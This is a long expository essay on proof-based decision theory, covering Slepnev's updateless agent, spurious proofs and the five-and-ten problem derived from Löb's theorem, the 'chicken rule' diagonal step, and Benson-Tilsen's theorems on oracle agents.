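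One could write this program today, but it would have far too many texts to check. Slepnev calls the method completely impractical and says he aimed to show that an agent with perfect knowledge of itself can still consider different actions. Benson-Tilsen (2014) credits him with a precise model of updateless decision theory.

In Newcomb's problem, suppose that agent()==1. Then the opaque box contains $1,000,000, the agent leaves the transparent box, and world() returns 1,000,000. Now suppose that agent()==2. Then the opaque box is empty, the agent gets the $1,000 from the transparent box, and world() returns 1,000. Each calculation gives a short proof:

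- agent()==1 implies world()==1000000
- agent()==2 implies world()==1000

Neither proof uses the code of agent(), so both stay short however complicated the agent is. The larger payoff is $1,000,000, so the agent returns 1. If the predictor calls agent2() instead, the agent also needs a proof that the two programs always return the same value, and that proof may be too long for the search to find.

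The algorithm also handles some games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose both players run agent(), and each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. The two calls return the same action, so the agent can prove that it gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, and it cooperates.

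Slepnev limits his claims to worlds that depend only on the action the agent returns. If world() could read the agent's source code or count its steps, it could penalise whatever design we chose, so no agent would do well in every world.

### Why false suppositions do no visible harm

In S, a sentence of the form "P implies Q" is false only if P is true and Q is false. Suppose the agent returns 1. Then "agent()==2" is false, so "agent()==2 implies world()==U" is true for every number U. S proves all these sentences, because a transcript of the agent's run proves that it does not return 2. In one of them, the payoff for taking both boxes is $10,000,000. If the agent found a proof of that sentence during its search, it would take both boxes.

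But then the sentence would be false, because the agent would return 2 and world() would return 1,000. Both programs halt, so S would prove both results by transcript. From "agent()==2" and the sentence the agent had found, S would also prove that world() returns 10,000,000, so S would be inconsistent. If S is consistent, then, the agent always gets the payoff it acts on. The search therefore never finds a payoff for an untaken action that is higher than what the agent receives, because the agent would have acted on the higher one.

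This is enough to prove that the agent takes one box. Suppose the search is long enough to include the proof that taking one box pays $1,000,000. The agent then chooses an action with a proved payoff of at least $1,000,000, and if S is consistent, it gets that much. Taking both boxes pays only $1,000, so the agent must take one box.

Slepnev also argues that the agent won't run into contradictions when it considers an action it doesn't take. Nesov gives the example of an agent that proves two different payoffs for taking both boxes:

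1. agent()==2 implies world()==1000.
2. agent()==2 implies world()==2000.
3. agent()≠2, because world() can't return both numbers.
4. agent()==2 implies world()==10000000, because a false supposition implies anything.

If the search is long enough to reach line 4, the agent has found a payoff of $10,000,000 for taking both boxes. If it then takes both, the transcript of its run contradicts S's proof that it doesn't, so S is inconsistent. If it takes one box, it must have found a payoff of at least $10,000,000 for that, which is also false, so S is again inconsistent. Therefore, if S is consistent and the search is long enough, the agent finds at most one payoff for each action. The payoffs then seem to describe several possible worlds, although only one of the actions is consistent with the agent's program.

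The proof of line 4 has to contain the proofs of lines 1 and 2. Nesov (2012) points out in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* that if neither of those is longer than L, the proof of line 3 is at most a few steps longer than 2L. Suppose the limit is 1,000,000 symbols. If two conflicting proofs take 300,000 symbols each, the proof of line 4 takes little more than 600,000, and the search would find it. If they take 600,000 each, it takes more than 1,200,000, so the agent might find both payoffs and never reach line 4. But if S is consistent, both payoffs are still no higher than what the agent receives, so the conflict doesn't lead it to take the wrong action.

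### Why the agent can't use this argument itself

This argument predicts the agent's action in a few lines, without a transcript of its run. A reader asked Slepnev why the agent, which has access to the same source code, doesn't make the same prediction early in its search. If it could prove that it takes one box, it could also prove that it does not take both, and then prove that taking both would yield any payoff at all.

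In *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control*, Nesov (2010) uses this consequence to show that no such proof can come early. Suppose the agent proves "agent()==1" with enough of the search left to add a few lines. It then proves a huge payoff for action 2 and returns 2. S has now proved something false about a program that halts, so S is inconsistent. If S is consistent, any proof of the agent's action is either beyond the search limit or so close to it that the extra lines don't fit. S does prove which action the agent takes, since the transcript of the agent's run is a proof, but the agent has to act before it could find that transcript.

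The reader identified the step of the short prediction that the agent can't take. The agent can prove from its source code that it returns the action with the largest payoff it finds, and it can also prove that it finds $1,000,000 for one box. To conclude that it returns 1, it must also prove that it won't find a larger payoff for action 2 later in the search. We ruled this out by assuming that S is consistent, but by Gödel's second theorem, a consistent S can't prove its own consistency.

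S can prove limited versions of its own consistency. For any given length, it can prove that no text up to that length is a proof of a contradiction, by checking each one. But such a check is much longer than the texts it covers, so it can't help an agent that needs the result before its own search ends. A shorter proof couldn't help the agent predict itself early either, because Nesov's argument applies however the agent arrives at the prediction.

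The same difficulty arises when the agent must predict another agent of the same kind. If the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma differ slightly between the players, they no longer face the same problem, so neither can assume that the other will make the same choice. To prove that the other will cooperate, a player would have to prove that the other won't find a higher payoff for defecting. Slepnev says that this amounts to assuming that the proof system is consistent, and that as far as he can see, even slightly unequal payoffs break the method.

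### Adding the premise that the agent maximises

Another reader suggested an axiom that the agent maximises utility. An agent that compares expected utilities needs a similar premise to deduce its own choice. In the language of S, the axiom could be that if "agent()==A implies world()==U" and "agent()==B implies world()==V" are both true, and U is greater than V, then the agent does not return B.

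For Newcomb's problem, this axiom leads to a contradiction:

1. agent()==1 implies world()==1000000, from the code of world().
2. agent()==2 implies world()==1000, from the code of world().
3. agent()≠2, from lines 1 and 2 by the new axiom.
4. agent()==1, since the agent returns either 1 or 2.
5. agent()==2 implies world()==10000000, from line 3.
6. agent()≠1, from lines 1 and 5 by the new axiom.

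The axiom is false for any agent with two or more actions, because in S, an action the agent doesn't take "implies" every payoff, however large. The agent's source code gives it a weaker but true premise, that it returns the action with the largest payoff among those it finds proofs for. The agent can't infer its action from this premise without knowing what the rest of the search will find.

The reply to this proposal was that an agent can know it is a utility maximiser but can't use that knowledge while working out how the outcome depends on its decision. Levi similarly denied that an agent may assume its own rationality while deliberating, but he saw no contradiction in the assumption, whereas here it makes the agent's axioms contradict each other.

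### Payoffs that are too low

Slepnev describes his result as a workable concept of "could" for a deterministic agent. The agent could take both boxes in the sense that its search finds a payoff for doing so and never finds a contradiction. He applies this concept only to the agent's own actions, and says the method would fail if one agent used it to reason about another.

As one reader pointed out, the argument guarantees only the payoff of the action the agent takes. It doesn't show that world() would have returned 1,000 if the agent had taken both boxes, and it isn't clear what that would mean for a program with only one possible output.

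In particular, the argument doesn't rule out a single payoff that is too low. If the only payoffs the agent found were $0 for one box and $1,000 for both, it would take both boxes. The statement "agent()==1 implies world()==0" would then be true because the agent didn't take one box. In Newcomb's problem, a complete search prevents this as long as it includes the short proof that one box pays $1,000,000. An agent that stops once it has one payoff for each action needs another safeguard, such as the diagonal step of taking any action that S proves it does not take.

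## How a proof about the agent's own action can mislead it (from 2010)

An agent that chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note by comparing proved payoffs can take the $5 without making any logical mistake. Suppose it has proved that it will take the $5. It can then prove that it won't take the $10, and since a false supposition implies anything, it can also prove "if I take the $10, I get $0". If it then compares $5 with $0, it takes the $5. The proof is valid, but its conclusion is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10. This is a spurious proof, and the five-and-ten problem is to design an agent that knows its own source code and still reliably takes the $10.

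In this story the agent has to prove that it will take the $5 before it has any reason to do so. But because of Löb's theorem, some agents can prove that taking the $10 would pay nothing without first proving that they won't take it.

### Origins of the problem

The problem began with informal arguments about agents that know they are rational. LessWrong's wiki entry *5-and-10* gives one, in which an agent choosing between $5 and $10 supposes that it takes the $5. It knows that it maximises money, so on this supposition the $5 must be worth more than the $10, and it concludes that it should take the $5. A reader in the discussion of *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that "I am a money-optimizer" is an empirical claim, and that an agent can learn that it is false by taking the $5. A person would reason that way, but an agent that has the claim as an axiom cannot give it up.

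The computer scientist Gary Drescher noticed this kind of inference in 2009, in discussions of Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, replied to him in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*. It describes an agent that selects whichever action implies, by the agent's own inferences, the outcome it most prefers. Yudkowsky credits Drescher with observing that an agent considering an option might infer that the option must have had higher utility than the others. Wei Dai answered that the inference is sometimes useful, because an agent considering an option should predict that a very similar agent about to make the same decision will choose it too.

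The problem's name also dates from these discussions. In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein (2013) links the name to a comment under Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*.

In the wiki entry's other version, sometimes called the heavy ghost problem, an agent looks for the option with the highest implied utility. It reasons that it will never take the $5, because the $10 is worth more. "I take the $5" is therefore false and implies any payoff, including an enormous one, so the agent takes the $5. Slepnev's argument about payoffs that are too high rules this out for an agent that acts only on proofs in a consistent S. According to the entry, an algorithm's vulnerability depends on what it can deduce about itself. For a proof-searching agent, the dangerous errors are payoffs that are too low, because the agent never tests them.

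A reader of Slepnev's *What a reduction of "could" could look like* described an error of this kind in 2010. In the example, the world pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2, and the agent gets its estimates from a function that assigns probabilities to logical statements. An "evil" function assigns 99% to "action 1 implies a payoff of 1" and 99% to "action 2 implies a payoff of 5". The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5, which makes both statements true. The function would pass a test that looks for bad functions by measuring how much probability they assign to false statements.

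In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev writes that Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs are a problem for updateless decision theory. Slepnev's post gives the formal version that Nesov and another reader had asked for.

### The derivation from Löb's theorem

*Embedded Agency* describes a simpler agent that chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note and gets whichever it takes. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x and y are 0, 5 or 10 and x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5. If it doesn't, it takes the $10 by default.

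This looks safe, because the $5 isn't better and a sound S shouldn't prove that it is. Write A for the agent's action and U for the payoff, and let P be the sentence

(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0).

The following argument can be carried out inside S.

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. Then the agent's search finds a proof of P, or of another sentence that favours the $5.
3. In either case the agent takes the $5, so A = 5.
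4. The universe pays out what the agent takes, so U = 5. The first half of P is true.
5. Since A = 5, the agent doesn't take the $10, so "A = 10 → U = 0" is true.
6. Both halves of P are true, so P is true.

S has now proved "if P is provable, then P", so by Löb's theorem, S proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

No line of the argument assumes that the $10 is worth less. S stays sound throughout, and P is true because the agent acts on it. S also proves directly from the universe's code that taking the $10 yields $10. This is consistent with P, and together they imply that the agent doesn't take the $10. An agent that has found P can therefore correctly prove its own action in a few more lines. P lets it know its decision before it acts, but acting on P costs it $5. *Embedded Agency* adds that further thought doesn't help, since the error is stable.

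*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, a LessWrong post, simplifies the derivation. The agent in effect follows the rule "if I can prove that I will take the $5, I take the $5". Because a proof of that action guarantees the action, Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists. The post argues that proving you will do something is not a good reason to do it.

Line 3 depends on the agent's program. An agent that found the proof and ignored it, or responded by taking the $10, would not make P true, and the argument in S would fail. Line 2 depends on how long the agent searches. "P is provable" means that a proof of some length exists, perhaps far beyond the agent's limit, but the agent takes the $5 only if it finds one.

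If the agent had no limit, line 2 would hold exactly, but the agent could then reach its default only by never finishing. With a limit, S can prove only "if P has a proof within the limit, then P", so the ordinary form of Löb's theorem doesn't apply. In 2016 Andrew Critch proved a version for proofs of bounded length, which covers such agents if the limit is large enough. A transcript of the run is always too long for the search to reach, but the spurious proof doesn't go through the search text by text. It only has to mention the limit, and a limit of one million takes seven digits to write. The length of the spurious proof therefore grows much more slowly than the limit, and the search eventually reaches it as the limit rises.

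### Searching to the end

Slepnev's 2010 agent, which finishes its search before it compares payoffs, doesn't favour either note. Suppose it finds a proof of P. It will also find the ordinary proof that taking the $10 yields $10, because that proof is very short. It can then prove any payoff for the $10, as in Nesov's example of two conflicting payoffs. If the limit leaves room for the extra lines, it takes the $10. P is then false, so S is inconsistent.

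The derivation from Löb's theorem therefore fails at line 3. A proof of P would lead the exhaustive agent to take the $10, so S can't derive P from the existence of such a proof.

Fallenstein nevertheless counts Slepnev's system as vulnerable, describing it as proving one payoff for each action and taking the action with the highest payoff. Fallenstein points out that S could, without obvious inconsistency, prove that the $5 yields 5 and the $10 yields 1, since the claim about the $10 is true if the agent takes the $5. This is a fair objection to an agent that stops as soon as it has one payoff for each option. An agent that finishes its search is vulnerable only if the ordinary proof for the $10 is too long for it to find.

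### A malicious proof searcher

An agent that lets another program search for proofs loses this protection. Slepnev's 2012 agent receives a proof and checks whether it is valid and shows that some action is best. If so, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it decides on its own. Slepnev first tried giving the agent a proof about what it would do on receiving that proof. This fails because the proof would have to contain itself plus further text, making it longer than itself. He then added a program Q that generates the proof, and let the proof refer to Q's output instead of quoting it.

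The world program runs the agent on Q's output. It pays $5 if the agent returns action 1, which stands for taking the $5, and $10 if the agent returns anything else. A proof counts as showing that an action is best only if it establishes both that the action yields some exact amount and that the agent would get no more than this amount without it. Let X be the sentence "if the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 5, and if it doesn't, the payoff is at most 5". Q searches all possible proofs, with no limit on length, until it finds a proof of X, then outputs that proof. X and Q refer to each other, which is possible by the same technique that lets a program contain its own source code.

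If X is provable, Q finds a proof. The agent checks it, finds no fault and returns 1. The payoff is then 5, so the first half of X is true. The second half is true because the agent took action 1. S can prove each of these steps, so it proves "if X is provable, then X", and by Löb's theorem it proves X. Q therefore halts and the agent gets $5.

The agent can be misled even though its test requires a valid proof that no other action pays more. A reader asked whether S must then be proving falsehoods, but X is true once the agent has acted on it. Nesov attributed the problem to the fact that Q rejects every natural proof and accepts only the spurious one, and that the agent acts on whatever Q finds. If Q could return a proof that another action pays $10, S could no longer show that a proof of X would reach the agent.

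Slepnev concludes that valid arguments can make such an agent choose arbitrary actions. With more notes on the table, whoever wrote Q could pick any note and get a proof that it is best. Q can't be wrong only about the payoff of the action the agent takes. A proof that action 1 pays $20 would lead the agent to take it and receive $5, which would make S inconsistent. A dishonest adviser limited to valid proofs can therefore control the agent completely, but only by understating the payoffs of the alternatives.

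### The order of the search

A program can behave like Q without anyone intending it. Suppose an agent considers its options one at a time. It first searches every text up to its limit for a proof that the $5 is best, and considers the $10 only if it finds none. During that first search, it ignores every proof that favours the $10. S can therefore prove that the agent would act on a proof favouring the $5, and if the limit is large enough, the agent takes the $5.

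Programmers might well choose an order like this to save time. Slepnev imagines that the code of U performs a long calculation before it returns 10. The ordinary proof that the $10 is better now has to follow that calculation, so it becomes much longer. The spurious proof that the $5 is better stays about the same length, because it doesn't require working out what U returns when the agent takes the $10. A search that begins with the actions that seem likely to have short proofs therefore begins with the $5. Slepnev also considers a version in which the long calculation returns 0 instead of 10. The agent may then make the right choice because of a spurious proof, and an observer would see nothing wrong.

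*Embedded Agency* also considers an agent with no preference for either note, which takes whichever action is better according to the first complete comparison it proves. If it looks at short proofs first, it takes the $10 in the simple universe, because it can very easily prove what each note pays. But Demski and Garrabrant warn that in a universe that behaves identically but is harder to predict, the shortest proof will skip the complicated part and be spurious.

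This is plausible, but the derivation from Löb's theorem doesn't establish it, as *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* explains. To show that a proof of P would lead this agent to take the $5, S must show that the agent won't first find a proof favouring the $10. S could check every shorter text, but writing out the check would make the proof far too long. A general guarantee that no provable sentence has a shorter disproof would also be enough, but the post says that the agent can't prove this. When a reader asked Slepnev whether someone could design a world in which an agent that searches by length is sure to find a particular spurious proof first, he replied that he didn't know.

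The post argues that the only alternative is an agent that looks for one specific sentence and ignores everything else. S can complete the derivation for such an agent, but the post finds the agent's failure unsurprising because it has been "hard-coded" and will either take the $5 or run forever. This description roughly fits Slepnev's Q. It fits the agent in *Embedded Agency* less well, because that agent accepts any proof that favours the $5 and takes the $10 if it finds none. Proofs that favour the $10 can't stop its search, so their order doesn't matter. Still, Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by treating the two notes differently.

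### Flint's car

Alex Flint's parable, *agency and the unreliable autonomous car*, removes the built-in preference. A self-driving car has to choose between a fast route, which would arrive at 1 p.m., and a slow one, which would arrive at 2 p.m. It has an accurate map and an accurate model of its own program. The car shuffles the nine sentences of the form "if I take the fast route, I arrive at X, and if I take the slow route, I arrive at Y", where X and Y can each be 1, 2 or 3 p.m. It then takes each sentence in turn and looks for a proof of up to one million characters. As soon as it proves one, it takes the route with the earlier arrival time in that sentence.

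The top sentence happens to be that the car arrives at 3 p.m. if it takes the fast route and at 2 p.m. if it takes the slow one. If this sentence has a proof within the limit, the car finds the proof before considering any other sentence, takes the slow route and arrives at 2 p.m. Both claims are then true, the one about the fast route because the car didn't take it. Flint concludes by Löb's theorem that the sentence is provable and that the car takes the slow route.

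The shuffle puts this sentence first one time in nine. The objection about earlier proofs does not apply then, because the car searches for each sentence separately and nothing comes before the first. No one has hard-coded the bad sentence, either. If the correct sentence is first instead, the car soon proves it from the map and takes the fast route. So the same program makes different choices in the same city depending on the shuffle.

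Flint was about 85% confident in the technical argument, and readers found a mistake in it. In the first version, the car looked for a proof that each sentence was consistent with its model of the world. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent S can't prove that adding a sentence leaves it consistent, so all nine searches would have failed. Flint changed the step so that the car looks for a proof of the sentence itself.

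The same reader pointed out that the ordinary form of Löb's theorem does not cover the car, because of the limit of one million characters. Flint agreed that this makes matters "more finicky" and referred to Critch's work. Critch's result applies when the limit is large enough, and whether a million characters is enough depends on how compactly the car's logic can describe the car's program.

Another reader thought the argument shows only that the sentence is true if the car takes the slow route, not that the car takes it. This is right about the reasoning up to that point. But the car has also proved that it would take the slow route if the sentence were provable, and from these two results Löb's theorem lets it conclude that it takes the slow route.

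### Whether realistic agents are at risk

Some readers of Flint's parable doubted that a car could contain a perfect model of itself and still have room for anything else. Flint accepts that a computer can't record the state of every one of its atoms, but engineers design digital computers so that people can predict them without that information. A program can also prove things about its source code without running a copy of it. The car would have made the same choice with a more detailed self-model, so it didn't fail because its model was too crude.

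Fallenstein considers another reason the problem might disappear in practice. A realistic agent usually can't find the best option, let alone prove that it is best, so it might instead be a satisficer, which takes any action it can prove is good enough. Suppose it requires at least $7. To take the $5, it would need a proof that doing so yields at least $7. If S proved this, the agent would take the $5 and get only $5, so S would be inconsistent. Spurious proofs concern only actions the agent doesn't take, and a satisficer never needs claims about those. However, it may settle for too little. If it requires only $4, it may correctly prove that taking the $5 is good enough, and take it.

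But Fallenstein thinks that a realistic agent might also be a "meliorizer". Such an agent has a fallback option and departs from it only if it proves that another option is better. This is a sensible way to improve on an existing plan, but it has the same flaw. If the fallback is the $10, the agent can prove that the $10 would pay $1, take the $5, and so make the proof's conclusion true. The agent in *Embedded Agency* is of this type, which makes its unequal treatment of the two notes look less contrived.

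Several writers attribute the problem to the use of the logical "if". A reader of the parable asked why confusing it with the ordinary "if" should matter more than any other programming error. *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* likewise argues that the five-and-ten problem arises only when a designer substitutes the logical "if" for "if I were to". Almost any other approach would avoid the problem, so avoiding it is weak evidence that an approach handles hypothetical actions well. This is a good diagnosis of the proof-based agents, but the designer must still define what "if I were to take the $10" means for a program that provably takes the $5.

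A reply in the discussion of *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* makes a similar point. It treats the problem as a test for any decision algorithm, which consists of asking what the agent could be thinking if it takes the $5. Many algorithms pass, and often an algorithm has to be changed before the test applies. The post's writer answered that this did not address the original doubt, which was about one step in the derivation from Löb's theorem.

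Making the agent uncertain doesn't reliably fix the problem either. An agent that is unsure whether its hardware will carry out its program never quite rules out taking the $10, but *Embedded Agency* argues that an agent 95% sure that it faces the two notes can often go through the same spurious proof within that 95%. Demski and Garrabrant study the problem because it suggests that the basic concepts used to describe choice don't yet fit an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. They don't expect anyone to build AI systems out of formal logic, and they don't predict that a real machine will fail in this way.

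## Agents built so that they cannot prove what they will do (from 2011)

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that has proved it won't take the $10 can also prove that taking it would pay nothing. In April 2011 Nesov thought of a rule that prevents such proofs: "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Under this rule, called the diagonal step, the agent takes an action a if S proves that it does not take a. This makes the agent counterpredictive, with S as its predictor. The box with two lights receives predictions and makes them false, but a sound S has no false theorems, so it never gives the agent a prediction to make false.

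In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev (2011) built the rule into a new version of his agent. He called the rule "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses.

### Two lemmas on Newcomb's problem

The new agent has a provability oracle, an idealised device that correctly reports whether S proves a given sentence. Slepnev constructs it from a halting oracle, which reports whether a given program halts. The agent queries the halting oracle about a program that searches for a proof of the sentence in S and halts if it finds one.

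Write A for the agent's action and U for the payoff. The agent has its own source code and the universe's, and does the following:

1. For each action a in turn, it asks whether S proves A ≠ a. If so, it takes a at once.
2. For each action a, it finds a number u such that S proves A = a → U = u. If some action has no provable payoff, the agent breaks down without choosing.
3. It takes the action with the highest u.

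In Newcomb's problem, action 1 is again taking only the opaque box and action 2 is taking both.

**Lemma 1.** S proves A = 1 → U = 1,000,000 and A = 2 → U = 1,000. Both have short proofs from the universe's code, which Slepnev's first agent also used.

**Lemma 2.** If S is sound, it proves no other payoff for either action. Suppose S proved A = 1 → U = 42. The payoff can't be both 42 and 1,000,000, so S would also prove A ≠ 1. The diagonal step would then make the agent take an action that S had proved it doesn't take, so S would be unsound. The same argument works for action 2.

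If S is sound, the agent passes the first step, finds only the payoffs in Lemma 1, and takes one box. S never proves that the agent takes one box, because a proof of A = 1 would also give a proof of A ≠ 2, and the diagonal step would again make a theorem of S false. S can't prove Lemma 2 either, since the lemma implies that certain sentences are unprovable in S. A stronger theory that proves S sound can prove both Lemma 2 and A = 1.

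Slepnev first wrote that the diagonal step would make S inconsistent, but changed this to "unsound" after a reader objected. The discussion under his post shows that the difference matters. Suppose the agent asks about action 1 first. If S proves A ≠ 1, it can also prove that this proof exists, and from that and the agent's code it can prove A = 1. S would then be inconsistent, so for the first action, consistency is enough to rule out a proof that A ≠ 1.

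Now suppose S proves A ≠ 2. S can show that the agent would then take 2, unless it had already found a proof of A ≠ 1, which would make S inconsistent. S therefore proves its own inconsistency. A consistent system can do this, for example PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". This system proves that every sentence is provable in it, including A ≠ 1, so it proves that the diagonal step makes the agent take action 1. It therefore proves A ≠ 2, and an agent that uses it takes both boxes and gets $1,000. A sound S never proves its own inconsistency, so neither case arises.

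### Why the agent needs an oracle

S can prove what an ordinary halting program does, because a proof can follow the program's run step by step. But the run of Slepnev's agent includes a step where the oracle reports that S does not prove A ≠ 1, and a consistent S never proves that a sentence is unprovable in S. A proof in S therefore can't follow the run past the oracle's first negative answer.

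Without an oracle, the agent would have to search for the proofs itself. An unlimited search might never end, and if it did end, the agent would be an ordinary halting program whose action S proves. Slepnev's 2010 agent had a limit on proof length, which he calls a magic constant because the universe's code doesn't determine what it should be. An agent with an oracle doesn't need this limit. It takes the action that S proves is best, if there is one.

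An agent with an oracle still needs the diagonal step. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, a reply from January 2012, has the agent look for lower bounds of the form A = a → U ≥ u until a time limit, then take the action with the highest bound. Like Slepnev's first agent, this one works because the bound for the action it takes is true if S is sound. But suppose we give the agent an oracle, remove the time limit, and have it return an error if there is no highest bound. If S proves that the agent returns an error, S also proves that it takes no action, and hence proves every bound for every action. There is then no highest bound, so the agent does return an error. S can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem S proves that the agent returns an error, and therefore the agent does.

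### The finite version

A real program has no oracle, but it only needs to avoid predicting itself until it has chosen. Nesov described a version for such programs in 2012. Suppose we know that the ordinary proofs of the two payoffs in Newcomb's problem have at most L symbols each. The agent first searches every proof up to a length slightly greater than 2L, and if it finds a proof that A ≠ a for some action a, it takes a. Otherwise it searches for proofs of the payoffs, shortest first, and can safely stop once it has found a payoff for each action.

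Suppose S had a spurious proof of A = 1 → U = 0 with at most L symbols. As in Nesov's earlier example of conflicting payoffs, this proof and the ordinary proof for one box would together give a proof of A ≠ 1 only slightly longer than 2L. The diagonal step would find that proof, and the agent would respond by choosing A = 1. Because the agent is an ordinary program, S would also prove A = 1 from the transcript of its run, so S would be inconsistent. Therefore, if S is consistent, the agent can find only the ordinary payoffs among proofs of up to L symbols. The oracle version needs a stronger assumption than consistency.

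As with Slepnev's first agent, S still proves that the agent takes one box, but every such proof is too long for the agent to find in time.

The programmer has to know L beforehand. This is easy for Newcomb's problem, because the programmer can write out the two short proofs and count their symbols. A reader pointed out to Nesov that in general the task may be circular, since the search limit is part of the agent's program, and raising it may lengthen the proofs about the agent and so raise L. Nesov agreed that L has to remain an upper bound after the programmer has set the limit. It does in Newcomb's problem, where the proofs don't depend on the agent's code, but it may not if the predictor runs a different program and the agent has to prove that the two programs always give the same output.

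*Threatening to do the impossible*, a 2023 post, rediscovered the rule in a version that doesn't require L. For each action, the agent goes through the proofs in order of length until it finds one that establishes a payoff. If it first finds a proof that it does not take the action, it takes the action. If the payoff's proof has n symbols, any proof that the agent doesn't take the action is therefore longer than n symbols. The post calls this Rosser's trick, after the logician J. Barkley Rosser, who in 1936 compared the lengths of proofs and disproofs to strengthen Gödel's theorem. After Nesov commented, the post's writer added a note saying that the idea already existed as "the chicken rule".

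The guarantee is weaker than Nesov's. It excludes a payoff that the program derives by first proving that it doesn't take the action. But a spurious payoff with some other, shorter proof would stop the search before the program could find the correct payoff and notice the conflict. The post suggests continuing the search for another 100 symbols or so, which helps only if the proof of the correct payoff is almost as short.

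The post also has a comic version for people. You consider the consequences of each option, but if you ever conclude "I definitely would not do that", you must do it immediately. Someone deciding how to enjoy a park therefore can't dismiss the idea of jumping into the lake, and has to think about what the swim would be like. A footnote recommends choosing a list of acceptable options beforehand.

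### A strong agent and a weak predictor

Nesov also applied the diagonal step to another program's prediction. In the problem called "agent simulates predictor", the predictor in Newcomb's problem has much less computing power than the agent. If the predictor runs for a million steps and the agent can run for a trillion, the agent can simulate the predictor and learn its prediction. The contents of the opaque box are then settled, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, so the agent takes both. A competent predictor foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent ends up almost a million dollars worse off because of its extra computing power.

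In Nesov's remedy, the predictor searches for a proof that the agent takes one box, and predicts two boxes if it finds none. During the first M steps of its reasoning, the agent searches for a proof that the predictor predicts one box, and takes both boxes if it finds such a proof. If the predictor's proof system is sound, it predicts one box only when the agent takes one box, so the agent never finds such a proof. The agent may still prove the conditional "if I take one box, the predictor predicts one box", which, together with the corresponding conditional for two boxes, is enough for it to choose one box.

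Wei Dai objected that the agent must eventually find the proof, because it can simulate the predictor. Nesov answered that the agent stops long before that. M is tiny compared with what the agent could do, and if the conditional has a short proof, the agent chooses as soon as it finds that proof. Stopping early may also make the agent simple enough to predict. Nesov listed as an open problem proving that the two programs arrive at one box.

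Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to treat as opponents. Nesov replied that he wasn't proposing a complete algorithm, and suggested applying the step to all sorts of facts. He thought that if the agent can predict an event only by assuming what its own action will be, that event is a good candidate for one it controls.

### What happens without the diagonal step

Suppose S can prove that if S proves the agent doesn't take action a, then the agent doesn't take a. In symbols, S proves □(A ≠ a) → A ≠ a. By Löb's theorem, S then proves A ≠ a. If S is sound, the agent doesn't take a, however good the outcome would be.

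A reader of Slepnev's post suggested a milder rule that runs into this. The agent would ignore any action that S proves it doesn't take, and choose the best of the others. If the choice is between a $5 note and a $10 note, the agent also needs a default in case S proves that it takes neither. Suppose the default is the $5. If S proves that the agent doesn't take the $10, then either the $5 is the only note left or the agent falls back on its default, and in both cases it takes the $5. S can verify this, so by Löb's theorem S proves that the agent doesn't take the $10, and the agent takes the $5. If the default is the $10, the same argument makes it take the $10. The default therefore determines which note the agent takes, even though the case it was written for never arises, and the values of the notes have no effect. The reply in the discussion was that such an agent tries to work out what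 it will do according to the laws of nature, when it should be working out what to do.

In *UDT with known search order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) works out what another kind of agent does without the step. For each note, this agent asks the oracle about possible payoffs in a fixed order and keeps the first one that S proves. If S proves that the agent doesn't take a note, it proves every payoff for that note, so the agent keeps the first payoff on its list. Otherwise S proves only the real payoff, which the agent keeps. The order of the lists then determines the choice. The table assumes that payoffs can be as high as $100 and that the agent takes the $10 if the payoffs it keeps are equal.

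| First payoff tried for the $5 | First payoff tried for the $10 | What S proves | Note taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $0 | the agent doesn't take the $10 | $5 |
| $0 | $2 | the agent doesn't take the $5 | $10 |
| $100 | $100 | neither | $10 |

In the first row, if S proves that the agent doesn't take the $10, the agent values the $10 note at $0 and the $5 note at $5, so it takes the $5. By Löb's theorem, S therefore proves that the agent doesn't take the $10. In the second row, the same argument makes the agent take the $10, but for a bad reason, a proof that taking the $5 would pay nothing. In the third row, if S proved that the agent doesn't take one of the notes, that note would seem to be worth $100 and the agent would take it. If S is sound, it therefore proves this about neither note, and the agent compares the real payoffs.

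Benson-Tilsen's theorem covers any finite number of actions and shows how to calculate the agent's choice from the real payoffs and the first payoff on each list. With two notes, the agent takes the $5 exactly when the first payoff it tries for the $10 is below both $5 and the first payoff it tries for the $5. The theorem assumes that S is sound, that the payoff depends only on the action, and that S proves the real payoff of each action. It follows that a programmer who knows only the actions and the possible payoffs can guarantee the best action only by starting every list with the highest possible payoff, or with a symbol that counts as higher than any number. This has the same effect as the diagonal step, and Benson-Tilsen concludes that playing chicken is the only way to win.

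A later theorem of Benson-Tilsen's does not require the fixed lists. It covers any program that learns about the universe only by asking the oracle whether S proves "if I take a, the payoff is u", and that chooses an action for every possible pattern of answers. If payoffs have no upper limit, and the program gets the best available payoff in every universe that determines the payoff by looking up the action in a table, then the program must in effect use the diagonal step on every action before it takes the best one.

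The proof is short for two notes. Let x be the note the agent takes when the oracle answers yes to every question, and let y be the other note. In a second case, the oracle still answers yes to every question about y, but about x it confirms only the real payoff. If the agent takes x again, S can verify that a proof of A ≠ y would lead the agent to take x. By Löb's theorem, S then proves A ≠ y, and the agent takes x even if y pays a billion dollars. To avoid this, the agent has to take y in the second case, which is the diagonal step for y.

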